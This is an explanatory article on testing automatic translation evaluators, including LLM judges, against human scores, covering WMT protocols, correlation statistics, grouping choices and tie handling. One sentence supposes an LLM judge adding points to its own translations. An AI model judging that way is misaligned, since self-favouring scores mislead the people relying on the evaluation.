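# Correlation with human judgments as a test of automatic evaluators: segment-level and system-level agreement, significance tests and rank clusters

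## What does it mean to test an evaluator against human judgments?

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores the quality of machine-written text, such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's reply. BLEU, a very simple evaluator introduced in 2002, counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human translation of the same text (the reference). COMET is a neural network trained on past human ratings to predict new ones. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead prompted a general-purpose language model to grade the text, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. The model or program that wrote the text is called the system, and one input with its output, often a sentence or a paragraph, is called a segment.

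People use automatic evaluators mainly because human scoring takes so much time. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) timed professional translators as they scored English–Japanese translations. Each paragraph-sized translation took 77.8 seconds on average when shown alone and 53.7 seconds when shown with two others. At the faster rate, scoring a thousand segments from each of twenty systems takes about 300 hours and gives only one rating per translation in one language pair. A developer who changes a model every week cannot wait for that. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) used two language models as judges to compare the team's new translation models with their rivals. Part of the comparison covered all 1,056 directions between 33 languages, which would probably be impractical for a panel of translators.

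An automatic evaluator is useful only if its scores agree with the ones people would give. BLEU gives a low score to a correct translation that uses different words from the reference, and a language model used as an evaluator can make less predictable errors. The usual test is to run the evaluator on outputs that humans have already scored and measure how well the two sets of scores agree. The result is an agreement statistic, which much of the literature calls a meta-metric.

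Researchers often skip this test. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. In 2025, 46% of the papers used LLM judges and 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers with an LLM judge, only 254 compared the judge with human scores. Existing comparisons suggest that the test is worth running. In 70 papers whose results Yang and colleagues collected by hand, LLM judges correlated fairly well with humans on overall quality, but the median correlation on fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

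### WMT and its yearly contest

Machine translation has the longest record of such tests, thanks to WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. WMT began in 2006 as a workshop with a contest between translation systems. The organisers publish source texts, teams send in translations, and human annotators score them. WMT reuses those scores for a second contest, in which teams send in evaluators to score the same translations, and the organisers rank the evaluators by their agreement with the annotators. WMT (2026) offers entrants an archive of human scores for every year from 2008 on. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 48 evaluators and 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems for each pair.

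### Where the human scores come from

WMT has changed how it collects human scores several times. The first two contests used separate scales for adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it is good language). From 2008, annotators ranked several translations of a sentence against each other. Three later protocols supply nearly all the human scores in current tests of translation evaluators.

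In Direct Assessment (DA), the annotator reads a translation and gives it a single score from 0 to 100. This is quick, and any competent bilingual can do it, but scores vary a lot between annotators, so organisers need many of them per system.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) asks for much more. A trained annotator, usually a professional translator, marks every error in the text and assigns it a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology and so on) and a severity. The annotator never gives an overall score, because a formula derives it from the marked errors. At WMT25 a minor error cost 1 point and a major error 5:

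$$\text{MQM} = -(\#\text{minor} + 5 \cdot \#\text{major})$$

A flawless segment thus scores 0, and one with two major errors and a minor one scores −11. The weight of 5 for major errors comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which fixed the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking of systems stable and telling the systems apart. The full scheme also gives minor punctuation errors a weight of 0.1 and a segment too garbled to annotate a weight of 25. Annotators can mark at most five errors per segment.

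Error Span Annotation (ESA) falls between DA and MQM. The annotator marks errors as minor or major, without categorizing them, and then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed the method in *Error Span Annotation* (2024). They reasoned that annotators who have just marked the errors still have them in view when they choose the score, and so should choose it more carefully than in DA. They also wanted to reduce costs, since they estimated that an MQM annotation can cost up to about ten times as much as a DA rating. Their third reason was that the MQM formula penalizes length. If a source text and its translation both repeat themselves, so that two major errors become four, the score drops from −10 to −20 although the translation is no worse. ESA scores don't have this dependence on length built into them.

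At WMT25, annotators used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two. WMT26 moved to contrastive ESA, the variant that Zouhar and colleagues timed, in which the annotator sees three translations of the same document side by side. The human judgments are estimates, because none of these protocols gives the true quality of a translation and annotators disagree under all of them.

### The data as two matrices

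However the scores came about, the data for the test have the same shape. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, set it out for summaries, and it carries over to any kind of output. Take $N$ systems and $M$ inputs, and let every system produce an output for every input. The human scores fill a matrix $Z$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, in which $z_i^j$ is the human score of system $i$ on input $j$. The evaluator's scores for the same outputs fill a second matrix $X$ of the same size:

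$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} z_1^1 & \cdots & z_1^M \\ \vdots & & \vdots \\ z_N^1 & \cdots & z_N^M \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} x_1^1 & \cdots & x_1^M \\ \vdots & & \vdots \\ x_N^1 & \cdots & x_N^M \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row covers all of one system's outputs, and each column covers the different systems' outputs for one input. A system's overall score is usually the average of its row. Segment-level agreement compares the cells of $X$ with the cells of $Z$, and system-level agreement compares the row averages.

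The matrices usually have more columns (inputs) than rows (systems). Of the three summarization datasets that Deutsch and colleagues used, two had 100 inputs and 16 and 25 systems, while the third had 48 inputs and 58 systems. Translation datasets tend to have more columns. Freitag and colleagues, for example, collected MQM scores for 10 sets of translations of 1,418 English segments and 2,000 Chinese ones. The human matrix can also have empty cells, because the budget doesn't cover scoring every translation or summary. At WMT25 the organisers sent annotators only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, reasoning that near-identical translations are little help in judging which system, or which evaluator, is better.

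The entries of $X$ and $Z$ can be on different scales. MQM scores run from 0 downwards, ESA scores run from 0 to 100, and many evaluators return a number between 0 and 1. This is one reason the field measures agreement with correlations, which ignore units, instead of subtracting one matrix from the other.

### Four agreement statistics

Suppose there are $n$ pairs of scores $(x_1, z_1), \dots, (x_n, z_n)$, each with one evaluator score and one human score. The pairs may be scores for $n$ whole systems or $n$ single outputs, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

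Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(z_i - \bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{z}$ are the two averages. Pearson's $r$ measures how close the points lie to a straight line in a plot of one score against the other. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no linear trend, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line.

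Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks in place of scores. If no two scores are equal, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. It measures how well the two rank orders match, and because of the square, one item far out of place costs more than several items slightly out of place.

Kendall's correlation looks at the items two at a time. Let $C$ be the number of pairs of items that the evaluator and the humans put in the same order, and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Then

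$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

This is the surplus of agreements over disagreements, as a share of all pairs. Pairwise accuracy drops the subtraction:

$$\text{acc} = \frac{C}{n(n-1)/2}$$

It is the share of pairs for which the evaluator's scores pick the same winner as the human scores, so random scores earn about 0.5, where the three correlations would be near 0. As long as there are no equal scores, $\text{acc} = (\tau + 1)/2$, and the two statistics carry the same information. (Equal scores spoil this, and statisticians have devised several versions of Kendall's $\tau$ to deal with them.)

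Pairwise accuracy is the easiest of the four to explain, but with few systems it changes in large steps. Kocmi and colleagues compared human protocols on 13 sets of translations, which make 78 pairs, so one reversed pair changes the result by 1.28 percentage points. ESA and a new round of MQM each agreed with the original MQM scores on 74 of the 78 pairs (94.9%). Kocmi and colleagues also reported Spearman's correlation because accuracy alone was so coarse.

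An invented example shows how far apart the statistics can be on the same data. Five systems have these scores:

| System | Human score | Evaluator score | Human rank | Evaluator rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 70 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 82 | 72 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 80 | 71 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 78 | 73 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 46 | 44 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's $r$ is 0.98, but Spearman's $\rho$ is only 0.10. The evaluator orders five of the ten pairs correctly and five wrongly, so Kendall's $\tau$ is 0 and pairwise accuracy is 50%, the level expected from random guessing. Pearson's $r$ is high because the evaluator correctly gives E a very low score, and a point so far from the rest has a large effect on $r$. Without E, $r$ falls to −0.80.

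The same thing happens in real data, usually in milder form. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) correlated several evaluators with experts' MQM scores for 60 translations from the ancient Greek physician Galen. BERTScore, which compares a translation with the reference using a language model's internal representations of the words, had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.43. COMET had 0.60 and 0.51. BERTScore therefore ranks above COMET by Pearson correlation and below it by Spearman, though with 60 translations the confidence intervals overlap and neither order is secure.

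Pearson's correlation may still be a reasonable choice. Lavie and colleagues explain that rank-based statistics assume the least about how the two sets of scores relate but discard the size of the differences, while Pearson's $r$ keeps the sizes but assumes a linear relationship and is sensitive to outliers. If humans find one translation slightly better than another and a third disastrous, an evaluator can reflect those differences correctly, but ranks cannot show that it does. WMT has not settled on one kind of statistic. It used pairwise accuracy for whole systems from 2021 to 2023 and relied on rank-based statistics at both levels in 2025. According to *Hy-MT3*, the official statistic for single segments in 2026 was again a relative of Pearson's $r$.

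### Two uses, two tests

The evaluator's purpose determines which pairs of scores should go into these formulas. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish two claims that people support with evaluator scores: that one system is better than another, and that one output is better than another for the same input.

The first use is the usual one in research. A team has two versions of a translation model and wants to know which to keep, or a reader wants to know which of twenty models translates best into Czech. Only the row averages of the matrix matter for this use, so the evaluator can misjudge many segments as long as its mistakes cancel out over the thousand or so segments in each average. The right test is therefore at the system level, with one data point per system.

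The second use relies on scores for individual translations, so errors don't average out. A program may generate several candidate translations and keep the one with the highest score, or a publisher may send low-scoring translations to a human editor and print the rest unread. A wrong score can then put a bad translation in the product, so the test has to compare the evaluator's scores with human scores one translation at a time. WMT therefore reports system-level and segment-level results separately, and the two levels had different winners at WMT25.

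Flagging bad outputs differs from choosing among candidates because it requires a cut-off. Adding ten points to every score leaves all four agreement statistics unchanged, but it may double the number of translations that pass a fixed threshold. An evaluator can therefore correlate perfectly with human scores and still let bad translations through. In 2026 the organisers added a task in which the evaluator labels each segment as free of errors or not, to find translations that can go out without further human work (WMT, 2026). Teams with an ordinary scoring evaluator could take part by naming a threshold for its scores. The organisers measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's $r$ applied to yes-or-no labels.

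## How is agreement computed for single outputs and for whole systems?

Researchers compute agreement at both levels from the same two matrices of scores, one from human judges and one from the evaluator. For whole systems, they average each system's scores and then correlate the averages. For single outputs, they correlate the individual scores first and average the correlations afterwards, if at all. Because of this difference, an evaluator can order every pair of systems correctly while getting most pairs of single translations wrong, and the opposite can also happen.

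### Whole systems

Take the average of each row in the evaluator's matrix and the average of the same row in the human matrix:

$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_i^j, \qquad \bar{z}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_i^j$$

This leaves one pair of numbers per system, and system-level agreement is the correlation of those $N$ pairs:

$$r_{\text{sys}} = \text{Corr}\left(\{(\bar{x}_i, \bar{z}_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

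Corr stands for any agreement statistic, such as Pearson's $r$ or pairwise accuracy. If humans scored only some of the inputs, both averages are taken over only those inputs, as in the formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026).

For an evaluator such as COMET, the system's score is the row average. BLEU instead divides the total number of matching word sequences in all segments by the total number of word sequences, and applies a penalty if the output is too short. If 1 word out of 2 matches the reference in one segment and 18 out of 20 match in another, the average of the two shares is 0.70, but the share over both segments together is 19/22, or 0.86, because the longer segment counts for more. The same difference arises with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters instead of words.

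Lavie and colleagues compute every evaluator's system scores by averaging its segment scores, though they admit that this is technically incorrect for BLEU, chrF and several of the submitted evaluators. They do it because soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), the system-level statistic at WMT25, needs new system scores for many random resamples of the data, and an average is quick to recompute. The averaging probably did little harm. Lavie and colleagues also computed ordinary pairwise accuracy, which doesn't need it, and the results were close: BLEU got 0.767 on pairwise accuracy and 0.770 on SPA, while chrF got 0.783 and 0.789. This is only a rough check, since the two statistics also differ in other ways.

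### Single outputs, grouped in three ways

Computing segment-level agreement also requires choosing which cells of the matrix to compare with each other. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) describe three ways to do this in *Ties Matter*.

The simplest is to ignore rows and columns and pool all the translations into one long list:

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \text{Corr}\left(\{(x_i^j, z_i^j)\}_{i=1,\,j=1}^{N,\,M}\right)$$

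Pooling tests whether scores are comparable across inputs and systems. The evaluator must correctly rank one system's translation of a weather report against another system's translation of a contract. A publisher that applies one threshold to all incoming translations needs this comparability. But pooling also raises the correlation of an evaluator that predicts which inputs are hard. Nearly every system does worse on difficult sentences, so even an evaluator that looked only at the source text could get a positive correlation.

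Grouping by input avoids this. It computes one correlation per column, over the $N$ translations of the same source text, and then takes the average:

$$r_{\text{input}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{Corr}\left(\{(x_i^j, z_i^j)\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

When outputs are grouped by input, agreement doesn't change if the evaluator gives every translation of a hard sentence ten points less, because those translations are compared only with each other. Grouping by input suits a program that generates several candidate translations and has to keep the best. IWSLT, a yearly conference on speech translation, uses this grouping in its 2026 *Speech Translation Metrics track*, and the organisers describe the result as the ability to pick the best translation of a given source.

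Grouping by system works along the rows instead:

$$r_{\text{system}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Corr}\left(\{(x_i^j, z_i^j)\}_{j=1}^{M}\right)$$

Here each translation is compared only with other translations from the same system. This is the relevant comparison for a company that has already chosen its translation system and wants to know which outputs to send to a human editor. A fixed bias for or against one system does not affect the result. If a language model used as a judge gave all of its own translations five extra points, the by-system correlation would not change. The difficulty of the inputs still affects the correlation, as it does in pooling.

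(By-system agreement is easy to confuse with system-level agreement. By-system agreement compares single translations and never compares two systems.)

The names for these groupings are also easy to confuse. *Ties Matter* calls grouping by input "group-by-item". Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, use "item level" for grouping by system, so "item" refers to opposite directions of the matrix in the two papers. In work on summarization, "summary level" usually means grouping by input. Gao, Hu and colleagues also complain that some papers never state which grouping they used.

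This omission is serious because the choice changes the results. The same paper ranked 32 evaluators on SummEval, a dataset of 100 news articles with summaries from 16 systems, using twelve agreement statistics: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, each at the system level and under the three groupings. No two of the twelve gave the same ranking. The rankings differed more when the grouping changed than when only the correlation coefficient did. A report of only "a segment-level correlation of 0.4" therefore omits the grouping, which matters more than whether the 0.4 is Pearson's or Spearman's.

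### What WMT has used

WMT first grouped translations by source text because its annotators ranked five translations of the same text from best to worst, which gives ten pairs. For each evaluator, the organisers subtracted the number of disagreements with the annotators from the number of agreements across all such pairs, divided by the number of pairs counted, and called the result Kendall's $\tau$. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015) point out in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* that this is a weighted average of many $\tau$ values, one for each set of five translations. A single $\tau$ would require one ranking of all the translations of all the inputs, and the annotators had not compared translations of different sentences.

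Direct Assessment made such comparisons possible, since it gives each translation a score of its own. Graham and colleagues proposed pooling these scores and computing Pearson's $r$, and they noted that an evaluator's scores for different inputs now have to be comparable. They tried the method on eleven evaluators for Spanish–English translation from the 2013 contest. SIMPBLEUR fell from first place to seventh, and TERRORCAT fell from third to last. The change in grouping is not the only possible cause, because the coefficient also changed, and so did the human scores, which were now averages of at least 15 ratings per translation.

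The proposal was adopted for a while. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, calls Pearson's $r$ the emerging consensus at WMT for both levels. But grouping by input remained in use. Freitag and colleagues describe the 2020 segment-level statistic as one that ranks the systems' translations within each segment rather than in one global list. *Ties Matter* describes grouping by input as the historical norm, except that WMT pooled the scores in 2021 and reported all three groupings in 2022. WMT returned to one grouping in 2023, according to Gao and colleagues. In 2024 and 2025, the segment-level statistic was tie-calibrated accuracy, a form of pairwise accuracy that gives credit for predicting ties. WMT grouped it by input because, according to Lavie and colleagues, translations of different source texts should not be compared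 with each other.

This reason seems sound if the aim is to test whether an evaluator can judge translations. It is less convincing if the aim is to flag bad output, which requires comparing translations of different texts, because the by-input figure doesn't measure how well the evaluator does that.

### A worked example

An invented example with three systems (A, B and C), four inputs and two evaluators (X and Y) shows how much segment-level and system-level agreement can differ. Each row of the table is one input.

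| Input | Human A | Human B | Human C | X on A | X on B | X on C | Y on A | Y on B | Y on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 72.5 | 67.5 | 60.0 | 0.575 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.650 |

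By mean score, humans rank the systems A, B, C. X ranks them in the same order, so it gets all three pairs of systems right. Y ranks them in the reverse order, so it gets none of the pairs right.

Comparing translations only within the same input gives three pairs per input, or twelve in all. On input 1, X agrees with the humans on all three pairs. On inputs 2 and 3, the humans prefer A to B and B to C, and X reverses both preferences. On input 4, the humans prefer C to B and B to A, and X again reverses both. X therefore gets 3 of the 12 pairs right. Y follows the human order on every input, including the switch on input 4, and gets all 12 right.

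The gap between A and C shows how input 1 causes the reversals. X's score for A minus its score for C is 0.8 on input 1 and −0.2, −0.2 and 0.2 on the other three, so A leads by 0.15 on average. This lead comes entirely from input 1, the only input that X judges correctly. X's scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 on that input but stay between 0.4 and 0.6 on the others. Without input 1, X's means are 0.47 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.53 for C, so X orders all three pairs of systems wrongly, while the human order stays the same.

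For Y the differences are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, so C's mean is 0.05 higher. Y correctly scores C higher on input 4, but by too much. The humans prefer C there by 20 points, no more than they prefer A on inputs 2 and 3, while Y's gap is four times as large as on those inputs. Without input 4, Y's means are 0.77, 0.67 and 0.57, in the correct order.

So averaging gives the most weight to the inputs on which an evaluator's scores are most spread out, while counting same-input pairs gives every input the same weight. Pearson's $r$ for the same data shows what the other two groupings do:

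| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| System level | 0.89 | −0.99 |
| Segment level, pooled | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Segment level, by input | −0.53 | 1.00 |
| Segment level, by system | −0.29 | 0.98 |

(Y's by-input value is 0.996 before rounding.) X's pooled correlation is slightly positive even though both of its grouped correlations are negative. Pooling mixes comparisons within a system with comparisons between systems, and X's correct ranking of the systems raises the pooled correlation.

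With a thousand inputs, no single input could change the averages this much, but a whole class of inputs could if an evaluator's scores for them were unusually spread out. Real evaluators do differ in how well they agree with human judgments on single outputs and on whole systems.

### Fourteen points or eighteen thousand

The two levels also use very different amounts of data. The English–German set from WMT22, which both *Ties Matter* and the 2026 paper by Gao and colleagues use, has 14 systems and 1,315 inputs with MQM scores. That makes 18,410 translations and about 120,000 pairs of translations of the same input. At the system level, the same data give only 14 points, or 91 pairs of systems. The Czech–Ukrainian set from WMT24 has more inputs (1,955) but only 11 systems, or 55 pairs of systems.

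At the system level, adding inputs makes each of the 14 averages more precise but does not add data points. With so few points, the measure is coarse. When Gao, Sicilia and Shi scored 31 evaluators on the English–German set with system-level Kendall's $\tau$, the evaluators received only 14 distinct values. Spearman's $\rho$ produced 23 distinct values, and Pearson's $r$ produced a different value for every evaluator. Pearson's finer values aren't necessarily more reliable, since they still depend on the same 14 systems.

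Outside translation, the number of systems can be much smaller. Wei advises anyone testing an evaluator with a system-level Pearson correlation to use at least five systems. Of the six datasets that Gao, Hu and colleagues collected, one for story generation and one for dialogue have five systems, and another for story generation has six. Five systems form ten pairs, so reversing one pair changes pairwise accuracy by ten percentage points.

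Gao, Hu and colleagues measured how this affects rankings. They split each dataset's inputs into two random halves, ranked their 32 evaluators on each half, and checked how well the two rankings matched, repeating this 1,000 times per dataset. Overall, pooled correlations gave the most stable rankings, followed by correlations grouped by input, those grouped by system, and system-level correlations. This is some reason to trust segment-level rankings more, but a stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one, because pooling may consistently reward evaluators for recognising hard inputs.

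The segment-level counts also overstate the amount of evidence, because fourteen translations of one sentence have a lot in common, so 18,410 translations carry less information than 18,410 unrelated ones would. Lavie and colleagues note that WMT25 also had fewer segments per language pair than earlier years, because a segment is now a passage of several sentences, whereas up to 2024 it was a single sentence.

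### An average of correlations is not a correlation

The by-input and by-system figures are averages of many correlations. Deutsch and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper on summarization that such an average is not strictly a correlation, because correlation coefficients are not additive. Averaging them is still standard practice.

Evaluator X's Pearson correlations on the four inputs are 0.89, −1, −1 and −1, which average −0.53. This average is not the correlation for any single scatter plot of X's scores against the human scores. Each of the four correlations is a fraction whose denominator depends on the spread of the scores for that input, so input 1, where X's scores span 0.8, counts no more than input 2, where they span 0.2. A single correlation over all the data would add up the numerators and the spreads before dividing once, much as BLEU does with its word counts.

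Pairwise accuracy doesn't have this problem as long as the matrix has no empty cells. Every input then contributes the same number of pairs, so the average of the per-input accuracies equals the overall accuracy. X's accuracies on the four inputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25, the same as 3 correct pairs out of 12.

The distinction matters in practice for Pearson's $r$ because the Fisher transformation, the textbook method for computing a confidence interval around a correlation, requires the number of data points. For a correlation averaged over inputs, it isn't clear whether that is the number of systems, inputs or outputs. Deutsch and colleagues tested the method on three summarization datasets by computing 95% intervals from half of the systems and inputs and checking whether they contained the correlation in the other half. For correlations averaged over inputs, the intervals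 contained it every time on all three datasets, rather than the expected 95% of the time, so they were too wide.

If all the translations of a sentence get the same human score, or the same evaluator score, the formulas for Pearson's $r$ and for most versions of Kendall's $\tau$ divide by zero, so the correlation is undefined. Researchers usually leave such inputs out of the average. With around 15 translations per input, many of them flawless, this happens often, and more often for some evaluators than for others.

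*Ties Matter* gives an example from the English–German data of WMT22. MaTESe, an evaluator that marks errors and derives a score from them, gives many translations the same score, and its Kendall correlation was defined on only 773 inputs. Metric-X, a neural network that predicts human scores and rarely gives two translations the same one, had a defined correlation on 1,133. MaTESe had the higher average correlation, 0.281 against 0.270. But when Deutsch and colleagues computed both averages on the 773 inputs where MaTESe's correlation was defined, Metric-X had the higher average, at 0.296.

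## How do current statistics treat ties and small differences?

Many pairs of systems or translations in a test are about equally good, so their human scores are equal or differ only by chance. Every agreement statistic needs a rule for such pairs, and WMT has changed its rule several times. In *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) trace this history for system-level agreement and observe that some new statistics brought back the problems of older ones.

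### From Spearman to pairwise accuracy

WMT measured system-level agreement with Spearman's $\rho$ from 2007 to 2013, because it assumes less about the data than Pearson's $r$. But ranks hide how close two systems are. Suppose humans give three systems average scores of 80.1, 80.0 and 60. Swapping the last two would be a much worse mistake for an evaluator than swapping the first two, which hardly matters, but $\rho$ is 0.5 in both cases. In 2013 the organisers tried alternatives, including "fuzzy ranks", which give each system the average rank of all the systems that humans couldn't reliably tell apart from it. In 2014 WMT replaced $\rho$ with Pearson's $r$. If the evaluator's scores in the example are the human scores with two values swapped, $r$ stays above 0.999 when the first two are swapped and falls to −0.49 when the last two are.

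Pearson's $r$ remained the official statistic until 2020. Its weakness is that it is sensitive to extreme values, such as the one very bad system in the five-system example. A single faulty score can also distort it. In 2020, COMET's submitted scores were wrong for one English–Chinese system. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) took a weighted average of that year's correlations over all language pairs. COMET averaged 0.853, well below the 0.906 of ESIM, another neural evaluator. Without English–Chinese, COMET's average rose to 0.908, the highest of the evaluators they compared.

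For single translations, WMT mostly used Kendall's $\tau$, but in four different versions. They differ in how they treat ties. As before, $C$ counts agreements and $D$ disagreements. In addition, let $T_h$ be the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, $T_e$ the number tied only in the evaluator's scores, and $T_{he}$ the number tied in both. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch and colleagues list the versions:

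| Years at WMT | Formula | If the evaluator ties a pair that humans separate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | $(C-D-T_e)/(C+D+T_e)$ | Same penalty as the wrong order |
| 2013 | $(C-D)/(C+D)$ | The pair drops out |
| 2014–2016 | $(C-D)/(C+D+T_e)$ | Halfway between right and wrong |
| 2021–2022 | $(C-D)/\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_e)}$ | Pulls the result towards 0 |

$T_{he}$ appears in none of them, so an evaluator gets no credit for correctly predicting that two translations are equally good. This mattered little while ties were rare, but they are common with MQM, because its scores are sums of a few whole-number penalties and good systems produce many flawless translations. In the WMT22 English–German data, humans gave two translations of the same source equal scores in 53% of pairs, and both translations were free of errors in 40% of all pairs.

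Some evaluators produce just as many ties. MaTESe tied 72% of the English–German pairs, and GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied 70%, while Metric-X tied 0.7%. Because of these ties, the ranks of MaTESe and GEMBA among the 18 evaluators that Deutsch and colleagues compared depended on the version used. GEMBA came first and MaTESe second under the 2021–2022 version, but they came 15th and 16th under the 2010 version. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its result under the 2010 version from −0.46 to about 0.15, even though this adds no information about the translations.

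The 2021–2022 version can be gamed in the opposite way, because the average excludes inputs whose translations all get the same score. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores to a few coarse steps, close scores became ties, more inputs were excluded, and the average correlation rose by a wide margin.

Exact ties are rare at the system level, where WMT switched to pairwise accuracy in 2021 based on a study by Kocmi and colleagues. They reasoned that people mostly use an evaluator to choose between two systems, so a test should count how often it ranks the two correctly. Their other reason was that scores from COMET and some other neural evaluators cover different ranges in different languages, which makes a single correlation across languages misleading. Pairwise accuracy uses only the sign of each difference, so pairs from any number of languages can be counted together.

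The data came from Microsoft's internal evaluations and included 2.3 million human judgments of 4,380 systems, compared with around 170 systems a year at WMT. Kocmi and colleagues also tested whether each difference in human scores could be due to chance. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems are equally good. A smaller p-value is stronger evidence that one system is better.

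| Pairs of systems | Number of pairs | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Significantly different for humans at the 0.05 level | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| Significantly different for humans at the 0.001 level | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |

Calculated from the first two rows, accuracy on the 1,627 pairs that humans did not clearly separate is about 70% for COMET and 60% for BLEU. Some of the disagreements must arise because the human averages would have come out in the other order with a different sample of sentences. Pairwise accuracy gives such pairs as much weight as pairs with an obvious winner.

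Kocmi and colleagues acknowledged this and reported that leaving out the close pairs hardly changed the order of their evaluators. That is reassuring for a collection of 3,344 system pairs, but in a WMT language pair with 14 systems and 91 system pairs, a few pairs whose human ranking is close to chance can easily decide which evaluator comes out ahead. Leaving out close pairs also requires a cut-off, so a pair with a human p-value of 0.049 counts in full and one with 0.051 doesn't count at all.

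### Tie-calibrated accuracy

For single translations, Deutsch and colleagues proposed to treat a tie as a prediction like any other. For each pair, an evaluator can predict that the first translation is better, that the second is better, or that they are equal. The statistic is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{he}}{C + D + T_h + T_e + T_{he}}$$

The denominator is the number of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One evaluator scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and reverses the other. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gives different scores to the translations in all six pairs that humans tied. The new statistic is 0.93 for the first evaluator and 0.60 for the second. The versions of $\tau$ from 2010, 2013 and 2014 all give the second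 evaluator a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78.

On its own, the formula would be unfair to neural evaluators such as COMET, which almost never give two translations the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a step called tie calibration, which counts two translations as tied if their scores differ by no more than a threshold $\epsilon$. To set $\epsilon$ for each evaluator, they sort all the differences between its scores, try each one as the threshold, and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy.

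Suppose humans give translations A, B, C and D of the same source text MQM scores of 0, 0, −5 and −5, and the evaluator gives them 0.92, 0.90, 0.87 and 0.60. The humans tie A with B and C with D, and prefer A and B to C and D.

| Threshold $\epsilon$ | Pair that becomes a tie at this step | Correct pairs out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 |
| 0.02 | A–B (correct) | 5 |
| 0.03 | B–C (wrong) | 4 |
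| 0.05 | A–C (wrong) | 3 |
| 0.27 | C–D (correct) | 4 |
| 0.30 | B–D (wrong) | 3 |
| 0.32 | A–D (wrong) | 2 |

The best threshold, 0.02, gives an accuracy of 5/6. The evaluator still gets C–D wrong because a threshold large enough to tie C and D would also tie A and B with C.

Each evaluator has one threshold for all the inputs in a test set. On the English–German data of WMT22, the threshold was 0.04 for Metric-X, 0.11 for COMET-22 and 4 points for GEMBA, which scores out of 100. MaTESe's was 0 because it already produced many ties. Metric-X came first, MaTESe fourth and GEMBA sixth, so the evaluators with many ties no longer moved between the top and the bottom of the ranking. The statistic is also defined for every input, so evaluators can't gain from dropping the hard ones. WMT used it from 2023 to 2025.

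The accuracy values are hard to interpret without knowing how many human ties the data contain. Calling every pair a tie would have scored 0.534 on the English–German data, while the best evaluator scored 0.605. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports even closer scores for 26 evaluators on the English–Spanish data of WMT24, where many translations were flawless. Accuracy ranged from 0.680, which an evaluator gets by giving all translations of a source the same score, to 0.689.

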